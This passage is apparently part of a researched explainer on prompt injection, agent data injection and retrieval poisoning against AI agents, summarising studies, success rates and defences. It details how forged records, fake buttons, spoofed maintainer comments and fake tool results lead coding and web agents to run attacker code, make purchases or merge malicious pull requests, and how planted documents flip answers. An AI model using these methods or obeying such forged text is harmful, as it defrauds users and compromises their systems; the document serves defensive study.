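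Sending uncertain cases to a person would not be enough either. These models return a confidence level with each decision, and when a false answer turned a correct decision by Jev 1.13 into a wrong one, that level was at least 80% three times out of four. In *Nudge the Judge*, Luo, Ji and colleagues (2026) flipped decisions in 81.5% of 2,273 test cases across 228 real applications built on Jev, though they used orders as well as subtler methods.

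### Training models to ignore planted orders

Prompt-based warnings are the cheapest defence. A more thorough approach is to train the model itself to treat outside text as data.

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) used ordinary software to put the developer's prompt and the outside data into separate parts of the input, mark each part with reserved tokens, and delete any copies of those tokens from the data. They then trained the model on examples that included some with an extra instruction in the data. For those, the right output was the answer to the developer's prompt, as if the extra instruction weren't there. The training minimises −log *p*(good answer), where *p* is the probability that the model gives to that answer when it reads the input containing the extra instruction.

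This cut the success rate of every hand-written attack tested to below 2%. Against Llama, an automated search for effective strings still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argued that a model should also learn which answer to avoid. Their training examples come in pairs. In one, the prompt asks for a Python function, the data describes a test for prime numbers, and someone has added a question about dinosaurs to the data. The good answer is the function, and the bad answer is a reply about dinosaurs. Training minimises

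−log σ( β × [ log(*p*(good) / *p*₀(good)) − log(*p*(bad) / *p*₀(bad)) ] )

where *p*₀ is the probability before this training, β is a constant (0.1 here), and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one. With this training, hand-written attacks on five models never succeeded. The strongest automated attack on Llama3-8B-Instruct succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 45% under StruQ.

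Both teams counted an attack as successful only if the model obeyed the planted order. In SecAlign's training pairs, the bad answer always responds to a different request from the developer's. But when someone plants a false rule in a spam email, "spam" and "not spam" both answer the developer's request, so nothing in the pairs would teach the model to prefer the right one.

Liu, Tang and Tung tried their attack on models with each kind of training:

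| Attack | Comments, StruQ | Comments, SecAlign | Reviews, StruQ | Reviews, SecAlign | Spam, StruQ | Spam, SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 18.1% | 2.1% | 11.0% | 0.8% | 16.5% | 12.2% |
| Topic | 12.3% | 15.4% | 7.2% | 3.4% | 39.6% | 84.8% |
| Criteria | 47.3% | 15.2% | 56.1% | 22.8% | 58.9% | 55.3% |

Against StruQ, the Criteria Attack was clearly the strongest on all three tasks. Against SecAlign, the topic attack did about as well as the Criteria Attack on comments (15.4% vs. 15.2%) and much better on spam (84.8% vs. 55.3%). Its average over the three tasks was also slightly higher (34.5% vs. 31.1%).

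The paper describes the Criteria Attack as invisible to this sort of training, which seems too strong. Rates of 15% and 23% are far below the 78–94% that the same attack reached on comments and reviews against undefended models. But the undefended models were different ones, and the StruQ and SecAlign models weren't tested without their training, so the comparison can't show how much the training helped. Some of the smaller figures may also be noise, because a label that flips for any reason counts as a success.

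Other defences share this underlying difficulty. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a platform for comparing attacks and defences, reports that when the attacker's task matches the user's, prompt injection can become plain disinformation, and many defences stop working.

### Watching where the model's attention goes

Another way to catch a false rule is to look inside the model. A language model has hundreds of attention heads, which each divide a fixed amount of weight among the earlier tokens to set how much each influences the next token. *Attention Tracker* (2024) uses these weights to detect prompt injection. It selects heads that normally put a lot of weight on the developer's instruction but put less on it during an attack, then averages their weights on that instruction into a focus score.

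In the working version of the software, each head's reading is the weight on the instruction divided by the total weight on the instruction and data. If a head puts 0.30 on the instruction and 0.20 on an email, its reading is 0.6. If a planted rule shifts 0.15 from the instruction to the email, the weights become 0.15 and 0.35, and the reading falls to 0.3.

The Criteria Attack lowered the focus score on all three tasks in *Reasoning Hijacking*. The drop was smaller than for attacks that give orders, but the researchers could still tell attacked inputs from clean ones. They plotted the scores but did not report how many attacks a given cutoff would catch or how many legitimate emails it would block.

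A later test gives reason to doubt that the signal would work in an agent. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, measured how often the detector rates a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one (chance is 50%). The rate was 97% on short, single messages but 57% on tasks from the *AgentDojo* benchmark, where the planted text sits inside long tool results. The clean and attacked scores largely overlapped, and in one model about 42% of the attention heads put relatively more weight on the instruction during an attack, the reverse of what the detector looks for.

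Kawasaki and Lee built a version that gives each head its own positive or negative weight. It reached 94% after training on *AgentDojo* examples, but only 62% after training on artificial ones. The *AgentDojo* figures come from just 51 samples, and all the attacks gave orders. A company also needs access to the model's internals to use any of this, which rules out most commercial models.

### Do stronger models resist?

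*Reasoning Hijacking* tested only small and mid-sized models, and every task was a choice between two labels. The paper warns that the results may not carry over to agents that work in many steps, or to later models.

The nearest evidence on stronger models comes from *On Task, Off Track*, which tested models available in September 2026. Its planted text does give orders, but they are for an answer close to the correct one. For example, if the correct answer is that the adrenal gland produces adrenaline and noradrenaline, the order is to name only adrenaline. The orders in the comparison attacks are for something unrelated, such as a link to a fake login page.

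With three tries per item, orders with unrelated goals succeeded 0.4% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.4% against Claude Opus 5. Orders for a slightly wrong answer succeeded 33.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 19.2% against Claude Opus 5. These orders succeeded least often against Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.6%, and most often against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 51.3%. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a large model trained with an improved form of SecAlign, the success rate was 3.2% for unrelated goals and 36.7% for slightly wrong answers.

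These models seem to reject planted orders partly because the orders are off topic, but a false rule about the task is on topic. False rules therefore probably still work on some strong models, though this evidence doesn't test that directly. The models also ran with reasoning off or set low, and more reasoning might have helped them. It is still unclear how often a model like Claude Opus 5 would accept a false rule that comes with no order.

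### The sixth problem

Planted text can also change how large a task appears to a model. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge. The second PDF also contained hidden text that software could extract but a reader couldn't see. It included a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation, and requests unrelated to algebra, such as one for the model to identify itself.

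Howard gave each version to Claude and Codex, AI assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI, and asked for a complete answer sheet. Neither assistant answered the request to identify itself, but both solved the sixth problem. Neither added anything when given the clean version. Howard ran each combination only once, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

It is hard to say whether the sixth problem was an order. Every problem in a quiz is an instruction, and the user wanted the assistants to follow those instructions. A rule against following instructions in the document would have kept them from doing any of the quiz. The assistants needed to know which problems belonged to the assignment, and they couldn't tell from the extracted text alone. An agent told to pay every invoice in a file could pay a planted one for the same reason.

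Both assistants mentioned in their answer sheets that the sixth problem wasn't on the visible page, so a teacher reading the sheets would have found out. The invoice agent can't add such a note because it returns only a decision and a vendor number.

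## How can text in one field pass for trusted data?

The invoice notes can also include a forged warehouse entry for 46 pallets. An agent that mistakes it for a real one compares 46 with 46 and answers "pay", which would be right if the entry were real.

Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. The attacker's text passes for trusted data instead of passing for an instruction.

### Two kinds of field in one record

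An email tool might return a record like this:

`{"id": 81, "sender": "mira@example.com", "subject": "Delivery", "body": "The lorry comes at nine."}`

The email service sets the ID and the sender, so those fields are trusted. The subject and the body are untrusted because whoever wrote the email chose them. The braces, colons and quotation marks are delimiters, which show where one part of the data ends and the next begins.

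The model has to work out from the delimiters which words belong to which field. An attacker can write an email whose body looks like the end of one record and the start of another, with a colleague's address as the sender. The email service holds only one email, from the attacker, but the model may answer as if there were two, one of them from the colleague.

This attack worked on ChatGPT and Claude when Choi and colleagues tested them with email tools connected. When the user asked who had sent a message, the assistant named the forged sender. In Slack, a workplace chat program, an ordinary member could make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, attribute a sensitive message to the channel's administrator.

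The researchers define the attack by contrast with instruction injection. In slightly simplified notation, a model M receives instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U, and the attacker adds text A to the untrusted data. Instruction injection has succeeded when

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

as if the attacker's text were among the instructions. Agent data injection has succeeded when

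M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

so the output is almost what it would have been if the tool itself had supplied the attacker's text. The left-hand side has the same form in both cases, since all the attacker can do is write in an untrusted field. Training of the StruQ and SecAlign kind teaches a model to separate I from everything else, but it draws no line between T and U.

A forged record also differs from an ordinary lie. A company could tell its invoice agent to accept delivery figures only from the warehouse. That rule would stop the supplier's story about a second lorry, which is recognisably from the supplier, but not the forged entry, which appears to come from the warehouse.

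### Why escaping does not settle it

SQL injection also relies on delimiters. An attacker's quotation mark can end a value early, so the database runs the rest as a command. But the database reads commands with a parser, a program that follows fixed rules and reacts only to the exact character. Developers can therefore escape the quotation mark (mark it as ordinary text). In JSON, a backslash before a quotation mark does this, and a correct parser will never treat that quotation mark as the end of a field.

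Tools that return JSON already escape the text they pass on. This protects any program that parses the result, but a language model has no parser. It recognizes records by learned patterns, so an approximate delimiter inside a field can pass for a real one.

Planted text can pass for trusted data even when its delimiters only approximate the real ones. Choi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 questions about JSON records containing planted text, and varied the characters that the planted text used as delimiters. The model returned the attacker's value 41.8% of the time with escaped quotation marks, 43.3% with curly quotation marks, which JSON doesn't recognise as delimiters, and 38.8% with dollar signs. The exact characters mattered more on web pages, where planted text succeeded against GPT-5.2 every time with the page format's real delimiters and between 20.0% and 53.3% of the time with inexact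 versions.

Zenity Labs' *Data-Structure Injection (DSI) in AI Agents*, a post from a security company, proposes that a related family of attacks works because a half-finished structure leaves only a few likely next tokens, which gives whoever supplies the structure a good deal of control over what the model fills in. This seems plausible, though the post gives demonstrations and no success rates. It recommends, among other things, rejecting any field that isn't in the schema. That would stop a model from adding fields, but it wouldn't catch the effect of a forged sender, which is a wrong value in a field the schema allows.

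### A click, a command and a merge

Choi and colleagues then attacked agents in real-world use, which required knowing how each agent lays out its data. For some, they could read the source code or look at the tool's output, and for others they reverse-engineered the program. Where the layout existed only on the provider's servers, they jailbroke the model to make it reveal the layout, which is less reliable.

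A web agent's software usually gives the model a plain numbered list of the page's buttons, links and text instead of the raw page. The software keeps a private map from the numbers to the real items. When the model outputs a command to click item 7, the software looks up 7 in the map and clicks the matching item.

The attacker posts a product review containing text that looks like another item in the list, a button for reading the rest of a review. The text gives this fake button the same number as the real "Buy Now" button, which the attacker can work out beforehand because the software numbers items in order. When a user asks for a summary of the reviews, the model asks to click the fake button to read more, and the software clicks "Buy Now". The choice passes every check the software makes, because the number belongs to a real button and the agent has permission to click it.

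This worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asks the user before it clicks, but its message included only the website, not which button the agent was about to click or why, so the user had no way to tell a good click from a bad one.

A developer runs into an error that other people are discussing on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix suggested by the project's maintainer, which is a sensible precaution because anyone can comment there. The agent's tool returns each comment with its author, and when there was no attack, the agents generally refused commands from unknown users.

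The attacker's comment contained a fake second comment, apparently from a maintainer, that recommended installing a certain package. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all accepted it as genuine and installed the package, which ran the attacker's code on the developer's machine. The tools were permitted to run such a command, and it was what the user had asked for, except that no maintainer had suggested it.

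All three agents ask for approval before running a command. But in the published example, Claude Code's message described the package as the one the maintainer had suggested. The user was checking the model's decision against the model's own description of it, which the forged comment had already made false.

**A missing code review.** A user asks an agent to look at a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, and merge it if it seems good. Normally the agent fetches the description with one tool call, fetches the changed code with another, and then reads the code.

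Here the attacker puts a fake copy of the second call in the description, along with a fake result that shows a small, harmless edit. The real change contains malicious code. The same three coding agents treated the code as already fetched, approved of the harmless edit and merged the real change. They could choose "merge" or "don't merge", much like "pay" or "hold", and they chose the wrong one.

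The approval message in Claude Code gave the pull request's number but nothing about its contents, while the displayed reasoning described the forged edit. A developer who opened the real code would probably have noticed, but would then be doing the review themselves. The agent's software is better placed than the user to catch the forgery, because it ran one call, not two. It could refuse to merge until it had fetched the code.

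Choi and colleagues reported all of this to the companies before submitting the paper. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser's developers had not answered. Choi writes in a later post on the web attack, *Agent Data Injection*, that it still works with Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than any in the paper.

### How often models misread a record

The demonstrations show that the attack can succeed, but not how often. To measure the success rate, the researchers built 157 test cases without a surrounding agent. In 112 cases, the model read JSON containing calendar events, shared files, emails, GitHub issues and comments, or reviews of academic papers. In the other 45, it read a web page in Nanobrowser's format. The questions were simple ones, such as who wrote the first comment, how many events there are, or which number belongs to the "Submit" button. An attack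 counted as a success if the model's answer contained the attacker's data.

| Model | Attack success, JSON | Attack success, web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The percentages in the JSON column are too close to rank the models. They represent 21 to 29 successes in 67 attacks, and chance could easily produce a gap that size. The models differ much more on web pages. Web pages are also easier to attack because the web agents don't escape the text they collect, which lets the attacker use the real delimiters.

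These rates probably include few accidental matches. A model asked for the author of a comment is unlikely to give the attacker's chosen name by chance. But a miscount of calendar events could happen to match the attacker's total, and the models got 15–19% of the JSON questions wrong even without an attack.

Attacks succeeded much more often when the planted text imitated a whole record, as it did for the JSON figures in the table. When the text contained only a few loose fields that didn't form a valid record, success fell to between 11.8% and 20.0%. A model apparently uses the overall structure of the data as well as individual characters, which may be why changing the quotation marks mattered so little.

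### Random names and stripped characters

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the purchase attack. It labels each item on a page with a random identifier instead of numbering the items in order, so a reviewer can't know which label the "Buy Now" button will have.

Choi and colleagues tested this idea on all six models. They replaced the item numbers on web pages with six random characters. In JSON, they added six random characters to every field name, so that "sender" might become "sender_k3v80q", and told the model to trust only fields with the right ending. If the characters are lower-case letters and digits, there are about 2.2 billion (36⁶) possible endings.

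They also tried stripping, in which software deletes anything that might serve as a delimiter from the untrusted fields before the model reads them. Many characters can serve as delimiters, so the software has to delete a lot of them. The table gives the range across the six models, with utility measured on questions without an attack. The results for random names are for an attacker who doesn't try to guess them.

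| Data and defence | Utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| JSON, no defence | 81.2–84.8% | 31.3–43.3% |
| JSON, random names | 74.1–83.9% | 0–3.0% |
| JSON, stripping | 67.9–72.3% | 0–3.0% |
| Web pages, no defence | 97.8–100% | 33.3–100% |
| Web pages, random identifiers | 97.8–100% | 0% |
| Web pages, stripping | 67.2–80.6% | 0–26.7% |

Stripping works fairly well as a defence, but it damages web addresses and file paths, which are full of the characters it deletes and which the model needs to answer ordinary questions. On web pages, it lowered every model's utility by at least 17 points and still let through more than a quarter of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

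Random names reduced utility much less. Four of the six models lost at most about one point on JSON, though Claude Opus 4.5 lost seven and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost five.

On web pages, attackers who guessed the identifiers correctly brought the attack's success rate back to between 60% and 100%, as expected if the defense depended only on secrecy. On JSON, the rate was 3.0% or less even after a correct guess. The JSON version also included an instruction about which fields to trust, while the web version only swapped the identifiers. The instruction, or the unusual names themselves, may have made the models more careful. The test didn't separate these two possible causes, so it would be useful to test the instruction alone.

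Random names work only in formats that contain names, so they can't protect plain text, which is one of the forms in which GitHub's own command-line tool returns comments. They also stopped fewer attacks inside complete agents, because an attacker can add a false entry to a list that the agent counts or totals.

### Forged messages on newer models

All six models date from the second half of 2025. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on newer models in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. They planted text in a tool result that imitated the end of that result, followed by a reply from the model and a new message from the user. The forged user message contained an order, so the attack is ultimately instruction injection, but it uses the same method as the forged code review.

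They used tasks from the *AgentDojo* benchmark. A model will refuse some of these tasks no matter who asks, so they measured how often each model carried out the attacker's task when the real user requested it, and compared that with how often it did so when the request was planted in a tool result. The tool results were in JSON, with the quotation marks and line breaks in the planted text escaped.

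| Model | Real user asks | Forged user asks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 47.5% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.7% | 27.3% | 83.6% |

So more than four times out of five, these models followed the forged message's request as they would have followed the user's, even with escaping. When the data was in *AgentDojo*'s usual YAML, another text format for data, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5.

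These results are surprising because the special tokens that open each message give a model a perfect way to tell a real message from a forged one. If an attacker types the characters that stand for a special token, the model receives several ordinary tokens instead. Edelman and colleagues argue that models don't learn to depend on the special tokens. In ordinary training conversations, the special token, the visible layout and the writing style all indicate the same speaker. A model can therefore identify the speaker almost perfectly from any one of them, and layout and style prove unreliable only when an attacker makes the three disagree.

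To see which cues models use, researchers asked them whether a given snippet came from a tool result. Some conversations had misleading content but no forged markers, and others had forged markers around random text from the internet. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong about the misleading content but failed on the forged markers. GPT-5.4 was wrong more often about the content. Training Qwen3.5-27B to resist forged markers did not make it better at resisting misleading content. Training it to resist misleading content helped slightly with a few forged markers but not with imitations of Qwen's own markers.

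A forged sender may be an even harder problem. The sender and body of an email sit inside the same tool result with no special token between them, so the escaping is the only reliable sign of where the body ends. The lack of a separating token also limits the detector that Edelman and colleagues propose. It uses the model's internal activity to find text in a tool result that the model is treating as the user's, and it separated attacked inputs from clean ones almost perfectly. A forged warehouse entry would probably get past it, because the model would correctly be treating that text as part of a tool result.

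### When the model knows where to look

Two tests from November 2026 had much better results, and in both the model had a genuine label or record to check against.

In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) set up an agent at an invented consulting firm. The software placed a header above every document with the author's name and whether that author was verified. In the system prompt, the researchers told the model to trust only this header and ignore any similar lines inside a document. They then put false headers into documents from unverified authors. In other documents, they put a false line that extended the agent's permissions.

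The ten models together followed the forgery in 25 of 300 runs (8.3%). Six of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, never followed it. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false permissions, and MiniMax M2.7 accepted 6 of 15. Overall, false permissions succeeded 17 times and false headers 8 times.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Siu and colleagues calculate that no successes in 15 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%, and they used only the simplest forgeries. Some of the models also refuse many requests. With all the genuine labels in place, GPT-5.4 carried out only 24.4% of the requests that really came in a verified colleague's document, so even if it had treated every forged header as genuine, it would have acted on only about 4 of the 15. Across all ten models and every kind of request in the benchmark, the agents failed to complete 37% of what they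 had permission to do, so a company that relies on such labels should expect some legitimate requests to go uncompleted.

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) looked at false warnings that make an agent give up on a task. With truthful labels showing where the warning came from, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave up 0% of the time, GPT-5.4 27% and Gemini 3 Flash 0%. With forged labels in the text, the rates hardly changed, at 0%, 20% and 7%. According to their records, the agents checked the warning against official data about the task. When the researchers altered that official data instead, the agents gave up at least 93% of the time, which was correct because the task's real status had changed.

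In the undefended tests, nobody had told Choi and colleagues' models which lines to distrust, and the models could look up the sender only in the record that the attacker had tampered with. The invoice agent is better off because it can request the delivery record from the warehouse's system. If its prompt tells it to count only the reply to that request, it has a reason to prefer the genuine 40 to a forged 46 in the notes. An attacker would do better to forge both the request and its reply, as in the code review, so that the agent never makes the real request. The payment software could guard against this by looking up the delivery itself before it releases any money.

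## How do planted documents change an answer built on retrieval?

Suppose the company keeps its purchasing policies, handbooks and old correspondence in one searchable collection, and the invoice agent searches it for the policy on short deliveries before deciding about the six missing pallets. A supplier who can add a document to that collection, perhaps through a shared upload folder, could change the agent's decision from "hold" to "pay" even if the invoice contains nothing unusual.

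Researchers call planting such documents poisoning the collection. It leaves the model unchanged, whereas poisoning training data changes what the model learns. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a medical review, describes hostile instructions in retrieved content as often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for tools already in use.

### From a question to five passages

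A typical retrieval system works like this:

1. Software cuts the documents into passages. An encoder, a model trained for this purpose, turns each passage T into a vector, a list of numbers written f_T(T). Texts about similar things get similar vectors.
2. When a question Q arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too, f_Q(Q).
3. The software scores every passage by how close its vector is to the question's: S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)). Sim is often the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.
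4. The software puts the k highest-scoring passages into the model's context, and the model answers from them.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the question about short deliveries has the vector (0.6, 0.8), a passage on delivery shortfalls at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A passage on staff parking at (1, 0) scores 0.60. The score measures how close the topics are. It doesn't depend on whether the passage is true or who wrote it.

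### The two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, introduced the attack that most later work builds on. The attacker picks a question Q and a false answer R, and adds a set of texts Γ to the collection D. If E(Q; D ∪ Γ) stands for the k passages that the system then retrieves, the attack succeeds when

LLM(Q; E(Q; D ∪ Γ)) = R

From this, the researchers derived two conditions for each planted text P:

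- **Retrieval:** P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ), so the planted text is among the k passages retrieved for the question.
- **Generation:** LLM(Q; P) = R, so the model gives the attacker's answer when P is the only passage it reads.

The generation condition is a stand-in for what the attacker really needs, because a text that works alone may still fail beside honest passages.

The conditions can also conflict, as when a text merely repeats the question, which makes it easy to retrieve but supplies no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to state the false answer as fact. If the attacker couldn't examine the retriever, they used the question itself as the first part because its wording would match closely. If the attacker could examine it, they used an optimiser to adjust the first part and raise the text's retrieval score.

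On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the first part alone was nearly always retrieved but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. The second part alone produced it 69% of the time, even though only about half of the planted texts were retrieved. Together, the two parts produced it 97% of the time.

### What the 97% measured

That result came from testing PaLM 2, a Google model that has since been withdrawn, on 100 questions with a collection of about 2.7 million passages. The attacker planted five texts per question and the system retrieved five, so about 96% of the retrieved texts came from the attacker. This usually left the model with no legitimate text to compare the false answer with.

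Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five passages were planted, here without access to the retriever:

| Planted passages out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The model's answer followed a single planted passage over four clean ones about half the time. In this test, "clean" meant only that the attacker hadn't written the passage, so the clean passages didn't necessarily contain the right answer.

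The scoring also slightly overstated the attack's success. A response counted as a success if it contained the false answer anywhere. One such response, from GPT-4, placed the false claim "in an alternate universe" and then gave the correct answer. When people checked GPT-4's answers on Natural Questions, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

### Weaker attacks in fuller collections

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini and a new set of 100 questions. It succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions, a drop they attribute mainly to the change of model. When they expanded the collection with more texts containing the correct answers, the success rate fell to 11% with a medium number of added texts and to 3% with a large number.

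In the medium version, planted texts still made up nearly half of the five retrieved passages. Two planted passages out of five had been enough for 76% in the 2024 test, so the other passages probably caused most of the drop to 11%. In the original collection, a search found only one passage with the correct answer for most questions. A widely reported fact therefore has some protection, but a company's rule on short deliveries may appear in only one document.

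Some attacks lose less of their effectiveness as the collection grows. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents an attack designed to work without the planted texts outnumbering the correct ones. In the benchmark, one version of this attack succeeded 88% of the time on the original Natural Questions collection, 50% on the medium version and 20% on the large one.

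Early tests also left out parts of a realistic system. Many systems have a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that existing attacks became much weaker once documents were cut into pieces and reranked. A planted text may need both of its parts to work, and cutting can separate them. The paper also presents an attack designed to account for cutting and reranking, which did substantially better. Reranking therefore helps the defender but is not a sufficient defense (*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, 2026).

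### One document against a forecast

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes how a single planted document might change the answer without copies to reinforce it. The document matches the intent of the question, has a complete chain of evidence where honest sources have only fragments, and shows signs of authority suited to the subject.

The best evidence on current models comes from forecasting, where people may put money on the answer. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, used 183 questions about share prices and 308 from prediction markets. For each question, they had a model write one news report of an invented event, with no instructions or forecast in it. The attacker knew only the question and could not see the target model, the retriever or its searches.

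The researchers first put the fake article at the top of the five passages the model read. Of the forecasts that had opposed the attacker's position, 82% of those on shares and 74% of those on prediction markets switched to it. Claude Sonnet 5 reversed 75% of its opposing share forecasts and GPT-5.6 reversed 87%. Running the system again without the fake article reversed 17% of opposing share forecasts, so chance accounts for part of the effect. A genuine article in the same position changed 22% of share decisions, compared with 64% for the fake one.

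Then they put the article in the archive and let the systems search it. Four simple retrievers found the article only 2–4% of the time. A better one, which combines word matching with vector search and then reranks the results, found it 15% of the time. The researchers also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, from their published descriptions. Both run several agents that search separately and then combine their forecasts.

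| System | Found the article, shares | Forecasts reversed, shares | Found the article, politics | Forecasts reversed, politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, best simple retriever | 17% | 33% | 33% | 31% |
| AIA Forecaster | 88% | 33% | 98% | 63% |
| Grok system | 90% | 41% | 97% | 74% |

The share results are more serious than they look. With a single search, about 20% of opposing forecasts reversed even when the system never found the article, because many forecasts were close to zero and could easily change sign. Most of the 33% reversal rate for a single search is therefore noise, whereas the article caused most of the AIA Forecaster's 33%. The corresponding noise on prediction markets was only about 5%.

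A user couldn't detect the attack by tracking accuracy, because the system's average accuracy barely changed. The attacked system was right more often when the attacker had guessed correctly, which roughly offset its additional errors when the attacker had guessed wrong.

### Searching several times

More searching gives a planted document more chances to turn up, even though it is meant to make an answer more reliable. Zhang and Stadie found that extra copies of an article added little to the chance of retrieval, while four versions written from different angles (such as earnings or the wider economy) raised it from 25% to 59%. Using ten agents that each phrase their own searches has much the same effect, except that the searches vary instead of the documents.

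Earlier results on search agents are mixed. PoisonedRAG succeeded 91–99% of the time with a single search, but only 52–72% of the time against an agent that chose its own searches. In *ADMIT* (2025), which attacks automated fact-checking, the same type of agent reached the attacker's verdict in 88–94% of cases. The attacker planted five passages per claim and the agent retrieved five per search, so the agent may have read little besides the planted passages.

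Agents that write long research reports are also vulnerable because what they find early shapes what they look for next. *FORGE* (2026) shows that one early document can steer the research plan towards further planted documents. *KidnapRAG* (2026) also tries to control the next search, but it puts explicit orders in its documents. An agent misled by *FORGE* might cite several sources for a false conclusion, all found through searches that the first document prompted.

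### A medical question with one bad page

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, tested health questions, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. They gave each model a single document and checked whether its answer agreed with the medical evidence. These are the results for 27 questions with neutral wording:

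| Document in the context | GPT-4.1 correct | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| One helpful page | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| One harmful page | 37.7% | 43.4% |

The harmful pages in this table were real web pages that people had written without designing them to fool a model. The researchers separately tested documents that a model had generated to mislead. The most harmful of these, written from scratch to support a false answer, damaged GPT-4.1's answers even more than the real pages did.

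Both models usually knew the right answer beforehand and gave it up after reading one page. However, the test skips the retrieval condition, and a model given only one document has no others to compare it with. When helpful pages were also in the context, GPT-4.1 could stay accurate. A patient who asks about an obscure treatment is probably less protected, because few good pages about it exist.

### Why filters for orders miss false facts

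Like the invoice notes, a planted document can give an order or just assert something false, and neither kind is stronger in general. In the 2024 tests on Natural Questions, orders succeeded 62% of the time and false facts 97%, partly because the system retrieved fewer of the orders. But with GPT-4o-mini in the 2025 benchmark, orders succeeded 94% of the time and false facts 62%.

Zhang and colleagues tested two defences, InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, that change how the model handles what it retrieves. Both worked much better against planted orders than against planted false facts. They cut the success rate of orders from 94% to 41% and 42%, respectively, but that of false facts only from 62% to 57% and 58%.

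A false policy on short deliveries, like the false rules in *Reasoning Hijacking*, leaves the agent's task unchanged, so a filter that looks for commands to the agent has nothing to detect. Making the filter stricter wouldn't help, because genuine policies are full of commands to staff.

A filter for planted documents would have to judge whether each document is true. Zhang and Stadie asked four models whether individual passages were fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fake passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones. If one passage in five is fake, such a filter would usually remove it, along with an average of nearly two of the four genuine ones. The models did better when told that exactly one of the five was fake, picking the right one 94% of the time, but a real system can't know in advance how many passages are fake.

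A system may correctly doubt a planted report and still not change its answer. In the AIA Forecaster, a supervisor model reads the agents' forecasts. In 29% of attacked runs, it noted that the event appeared in only one report or was missing from other coverage. It can replace the agents' average only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

### Five passages and a vote

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a defence that doesn't need to recognise the planted text. Their system, RobustRAG, has the model answer separately from each passage (or small group of passages) and then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt the answer based on it but can't affect the others.

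A majority vote is enough when the choice is from a fixed list. Suppose the invoice agent retrieves five passages about short deliveries, and each genuine one leads to "hold" while each planted one leads to "pay". Two planted passages leave the vote at 3–2 for "hold", so the attacker needs a third to make it 3–2 for "pay".

To prove that an answer is safe, suppose that k′ of the k retrieved passages are planted. The remaining k − k′ honest passages vote, and the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by some margin. If

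votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up > k′

then nothing in the planted passages can change the result, because k′ passages can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up. With two planted passages, the honest vote is 3–0, and 3 is greater than 2. With three, it is 2–0, and 2 is less than 3.

However, the honest passages have to agree. If two of the five passages are planted and one of the three honest ones doesn't mention the rule, the attacker can force a 2–2 tie. If that honest passage is instead an outdated policy that leads to "pay", the attacker wins 3–2.

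Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" can mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword, then has the model write a final answer from the common keywords. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next token.

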